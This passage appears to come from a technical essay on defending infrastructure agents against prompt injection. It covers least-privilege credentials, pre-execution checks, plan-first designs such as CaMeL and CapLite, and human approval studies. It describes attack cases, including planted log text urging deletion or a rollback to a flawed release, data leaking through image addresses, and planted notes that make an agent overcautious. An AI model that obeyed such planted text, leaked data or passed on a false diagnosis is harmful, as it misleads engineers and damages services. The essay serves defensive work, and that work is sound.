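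A quarantined model could reduce such notes to entries from a short, fixed list, such as `ask_owner_first` or `do_not_restart`. The list should contain only restrictions, never permissions, so that planted text can't authorise anything. Planted text could still make the agent more cautious than necessary, which would cause delays and might block an urgent repair. The model could also miss a warning, so the operator should keep critical rules in the agent's own policy and not in an annotation.

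Commit messages probably lose the most meaning when sanitised. Software or a quarantined model can extract the type of change, the related issue number and the identifier of any commit that the change reverses, which is often enough to list the commits that may have caused a bad deployment. The rest of the message usually explains why someone made the change. An agent needs that reason when deciding whether a change is safe to undo, and the code rarely contains it. An agent that investigates old commits from typed values alone might lose as much as Jacob and colleagues' bug fixer did. An operator may do better to show the agent the full commit message and restrict its tools while it reads.

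## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Detectors, schemas and sanitisers are meant to keep planted text from influencing an agent. Cloud Native Now's *Prompt Injection in Cloud-Native AI Is Now an Access Control Problem* recommends assuming that someone will eventually manipulate the agent, and making sure that manipulation alone can't cause damage. In its example, an agent investigating a failing checkout service reads a document with a planted instruction to delete the service. The engineer gets a bad answer if the agent can only report its findings, but the shop may go offline if the agent can also delete deployments.

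### Read-only access and separate credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that agents usually break this principle, because a single model can call any tool at any time, even right after reading a stranger's text.

Read-only access stops a misled agent from changing or deleting anything, but not from disclosing data. In Docker Desktop, Gordon had only reading tools and still sent data out through image addresses. Cloud Native Now therefore says that an agent that checks whether containers are healthy should not be able to read secrets or delete containers. An operator also needs to restrict the addresses the agent can contact. Even then, the agent can pass a false diagnosis to an engineer.

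Separate credentials for each task limit how far and how long a mistake can spread. Cloud Native Now suggests issuing a credential for one approved operation and revoking it when the operation ends. If Cline's publishing token had expired after each release, the attacker probably couldn't have used it on 17 February. A short lifetime doesn't stop an agent from doing harm during the approved operation.

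It can be hard to make a credential narrow enough. This Kubernetes role is meant to let an agent restart one service:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: restart-checkout
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

The role covers only the `checkout` deployment, so the agent can't access the database. But the usual way to restart a deployment is to change an annotation inside it, and the `patch` permission this requires also lets the agent change the container image. An operator can prevent this by giving the credential to a small restart tool instead of the agent. The agent then supplies only the name of a service, and the tool changes only the annotation.

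Kim and colleagues divide the agent as well as its credentials. A trusted agent holds the powerful tools, an untrusted agent with few permissions reads outside data, and further checks apply when that data would affect a powerful tool. On two benchmarks, no attack succeeded. On AgentBench OS, which consists of command-line tasks, the divided agent completed 67.8% of tasks securely, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary agent.

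### Rules that check a command before it runs

Besides using credentials to limit which systems an agent can reach, operators can check each of its requests against a rule. This check has to run outside the model, because a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt, as Llama 3.3 70B often did in *LogJack*.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes Progent, a system that checks the tool name and arguments of every call against fixed rules. Checking the arguments matters because a misled agent can do harm even with a permitted tool, for example by scaling a service to thousands of unnecessary copies.

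A list of forbidden commands is a weak rule, for the reason Guan gave after Anthropic blocked just one. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, start from permitted actions instead. Their agent responds to security alerts, and its model never writes a command. It picks an action from a short list, such as blocking a network address or stopping a process, and fills in the target. Ordinary software then does the rest:

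1. It checks that the action is on the list.
2. It checks that the target has the right format, such as a valid network address.
3. It inserts the target into a command that a developer wrote in advance.
4. It scans the finished command for forbidden programs and special characters.

In a test with three simulated attack sequences, the model sometimes chose an imprecise target or switched to a different action, and the checks caught both kinds of error. Planted text can't add a new command to this system, but it can influence which action and target the model picks. For example, it could lead the model to block a valid network address that belongs to the company's payment provider, which would stop sales. To prevent this, the operator could add a list of addresses that the software must never block.

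*PocketAgents* (2026) narrows the choice of target further by requiring the agent to name one that appears in the session's telemetry. This should catch targets the model invents, but it is less useful against an attacker who can write to the telemetry, because they may be able to put a real target's name there.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

An action can comply with every rule and still be unrelated to the user's request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads untrusted text, so the text can't add new ones.

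In one strict design, the model translates the user's request into a predefined action and never sees the result. This keeps text planted in metadata from reaching the model, but it also prevents the model from investigating anything.

A more flexible agent lists its tool calls first and then carries them out. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. The risk is greater when the planned tools are general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant whose plan includes only finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public drive.

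CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list with a program. A model writes the program from the user's request, and a model without tools reads any untrusted text, as in Willison's dual-model pattern. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules about where values may go. A program in this style for an operations task might look like this:

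```python
logs = get_logs("checkout", minutes=30)
cause = ask_quarantined_model(logs, options=["out_of_memory", "bad_config", "unknown"])
if cause == "out_of_memory":
    restart("checkout")
else:
    report(cause)
```

A planted log entry could lead the quarantined model to answer `out_of_memory`, which would cause a needless restart. It couldn't make the agent install software, because the program has no code for that.

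According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. But the steps of AgentDojo's office and travel tasks are often clear from the request.

### Incident response and plans made in advance

The program above can respond only to causes its author thought of. Pasquini and colleagues object that defences based on policies or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, don't easily extend to "open-ended, multi-stage, and loosely defined tasks" such as incident response. They spend only one sentence on this and didn't test CaMeL on an outage.

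The objection is still reasonable. In one of their own runs, the agent listed the available metrics, read three of them, and then read the web server's logs and the traces. An engineer could have planned those queries, but the result of one query often determines the next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for file tasks, and note that a database agent that never sees its query results can't judge whether it has enough data to answer.

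*Sapien* (2026) also describes CaMeL's fixed programs as suitable only for single-turn tasks. It instead proposes policies that permit many sequences of actions and can take account of information the agent finds along the way. Someone still has to decide which sequences are acceptable.

Another reply is that investigation is usually more open-ended than repair. An operator may be unable to list every query an agent will need but can often list the repairs it may make, as Koutidis and colleagues did. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan that sets every step in advance than against one that sets only the changes.

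### How CapLite separates targets from text

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) requires the agent to choose its write calls, the ones that change something, before it reads any data. The agent can still adapt its reading to what it finds.

CapLite decides what to protect by looking at each tool's schema and description. It first sorts tools by their verbs, so a tool that begins with "get" or "search" is for reading and one that begins with "send" or "delete" is for writing. It refuses to use a tool whose verb it doesn't know. It then sorts the arguments of each write tool:

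| Kind of argument | Examples | Must the user's request state the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: whom or what the action affects | Recipient, amount, account, object identifier, web address | Yes, or the user must confirm it |
| Free text | Message body, title, comment | No |
| Date or time | Start of a meeting | No |
| Fixed option | True or false, or a value from an enum | Not in the final check |

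An argument counts as authority unless the schema shows that it belongs to another kind, which is the safer default. A web address counts as authority even in a tool that only reads data, because loading an attacker's address can itself leak data.

A task then goes through these stages:

1. A planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and commits to the write calls. It leaves blanks for values that the agent has to look up.
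2. A reader makes up to ten reading calls and can choose each one in light of the last.
3. A binder fills the blanks by choosing from values that software extracted from the results. For authority arguments, it may choose only values that also appear in the request.
4. A composer writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Ordinary software checks each write call. Every authority value must exactly match one in the request, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1.
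6. A reporter writes the final answer for the user.

If the agent finds a recipient that the user described but didn't name, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The tests counted every such question as a failure.

Xu and colleagues ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. The same model played every role in each defence:

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
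|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite's result of zero successful attacks is more convincing than most such results, because it follows from how the software works. Two attacks designed against CapLite itself also failed. When the researchers removed the final check, on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they let the planner add write calls after reading, 53 succeeded.

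CapLite completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures, the planner had chosen the wrong write calls or left out a necessary one. CaMeL also did far worse here than its 77%, largely because small models struggle to write its programs. One model produced no working program in 68% of its runs. These figures therefore don't reliably predict how either defence would perform with a large model.

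Under CapLite, planted text can still influence which reading calls the agent makes, dates and times, free text, and the final answer. In one AgentDojo attack, the planted text was only an instruction to include a certain sentence in the answer, and CapLite's agent followed it. This gap is serious for an operations agent because the final answer contains the diagnosis. CapLite could stop the agent from installing an attacker's software, but the agent could still tell the engineer to install it.

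Nobody seems to have tested CapLite on infrastructure tools, and its published word lists would need changes before it could be used there. The lists don't include "restart", so CapLite would refuse a tool called `restart_service`. They also treat any argument called `content` as free text. If a tool accepted a whole Kubernetes manifest under that name, planted text could influence the manifest, including which image to run. An operator should mark such an argument as authority or replace it with separate fields.

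### Can a reviewer tell a false remedy from a real one?

Most of these designs rely on a person to decide when the software can't. This works well if the agent's request is plainly unrelated to the task, but an agent misled into a false diagnosis will propose a remedy that fits it, so the reviewer may see nothing wrong.

People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

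Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people approve harmful requests. They recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent doing office work, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a file to the auditor, which looked harmless, but it had built the file from the full invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

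| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

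More information clearly helped, although people took twice as long to decide. Stating the overall effect may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the statement's effect on harmful approvals could be anything from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

These figures may not apply to incident response. The volunteers weren't on-call engineers, and they saw malicious requests far more often than an engineer would, which may have kept them alert. Every harmful request also broke a rule the user had set. A rollback to a vulnerable version might not break any rule, and a reviewer reading the full log would see the planted explanation presented as evidence for the rollback.

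No published study seems to have measured how often engineers approve a remedy that came from planted text. Raval and colleagues assume that a well-written but false explanation will mislead an operator, though they say they didn't test this. They cite older research in which people accepted incorrect automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of an agent that diagnoses Kubernetes faults, is slightly more reassuring because the six engineers it involved check each suggested command before they run it. However, this check may not catch a planted remedy, since a command can be correct in every detail even when the reason for running it is false.

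A better approval prompt would show where the agent's diagnosis came from. If engineers could see that the only evidence for a faulty release was a user name in a failed login, most would probably investigate further. Cloud Native Now recommends extra scrutiny for actions based mainly on low-trust sources, and says that a policy, not the agent, should determine when approval is required.

### Restarting a failing service

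Suppose an engineer writes, "Checkout is failing. Find out why, and restart it if that would help." A stranger has planted a false explanation in the service's logs, which blames the latest release and recommends an older version with a known flaw. This table applies the controls to each step, as an illustration and not a test result:

| Step | Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
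| The agent reads logs, metrics and the manifest | A read-only credential for the shop's namespace, without access to secrets | Changes during the investigation, and theft of stored passwords | The agent reads the false explanation |
| The agent tries to load a web page for more information | A list of addresses it may contact | Disclosure to an outside server | Sensitive log text may still appear in its report |
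| The agent decides to install the older version | A write list, fixed in advance, that contains only a restart | The rollback | The agent can still recommend it |
| The agent requests a restart | Software checks that the target is `checkout` and that no restart took place in the past hour | Restarts of other services, and repeated restarts | One needless restart |
| The restart tool runs | A credential that expires after the operation | Later use of the same access | Harm from the restart itself |

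The operator could let the agent restart a service once without approval, but require a person to approve a second restart within the hour or any other change. One restart does little harm if the service runs several copies and replaces them one at a time, and engineers will read approval requests more carefully if they see fewer of them.

The false recommendation still reaches the engineer, who may well have permission to install the older version. Before installing it, the engineer should check whether the errors began when the new release went live, using deployment times and error counts from before the stranger's requests. If the errors began a day before the release, the release didn't cause them.
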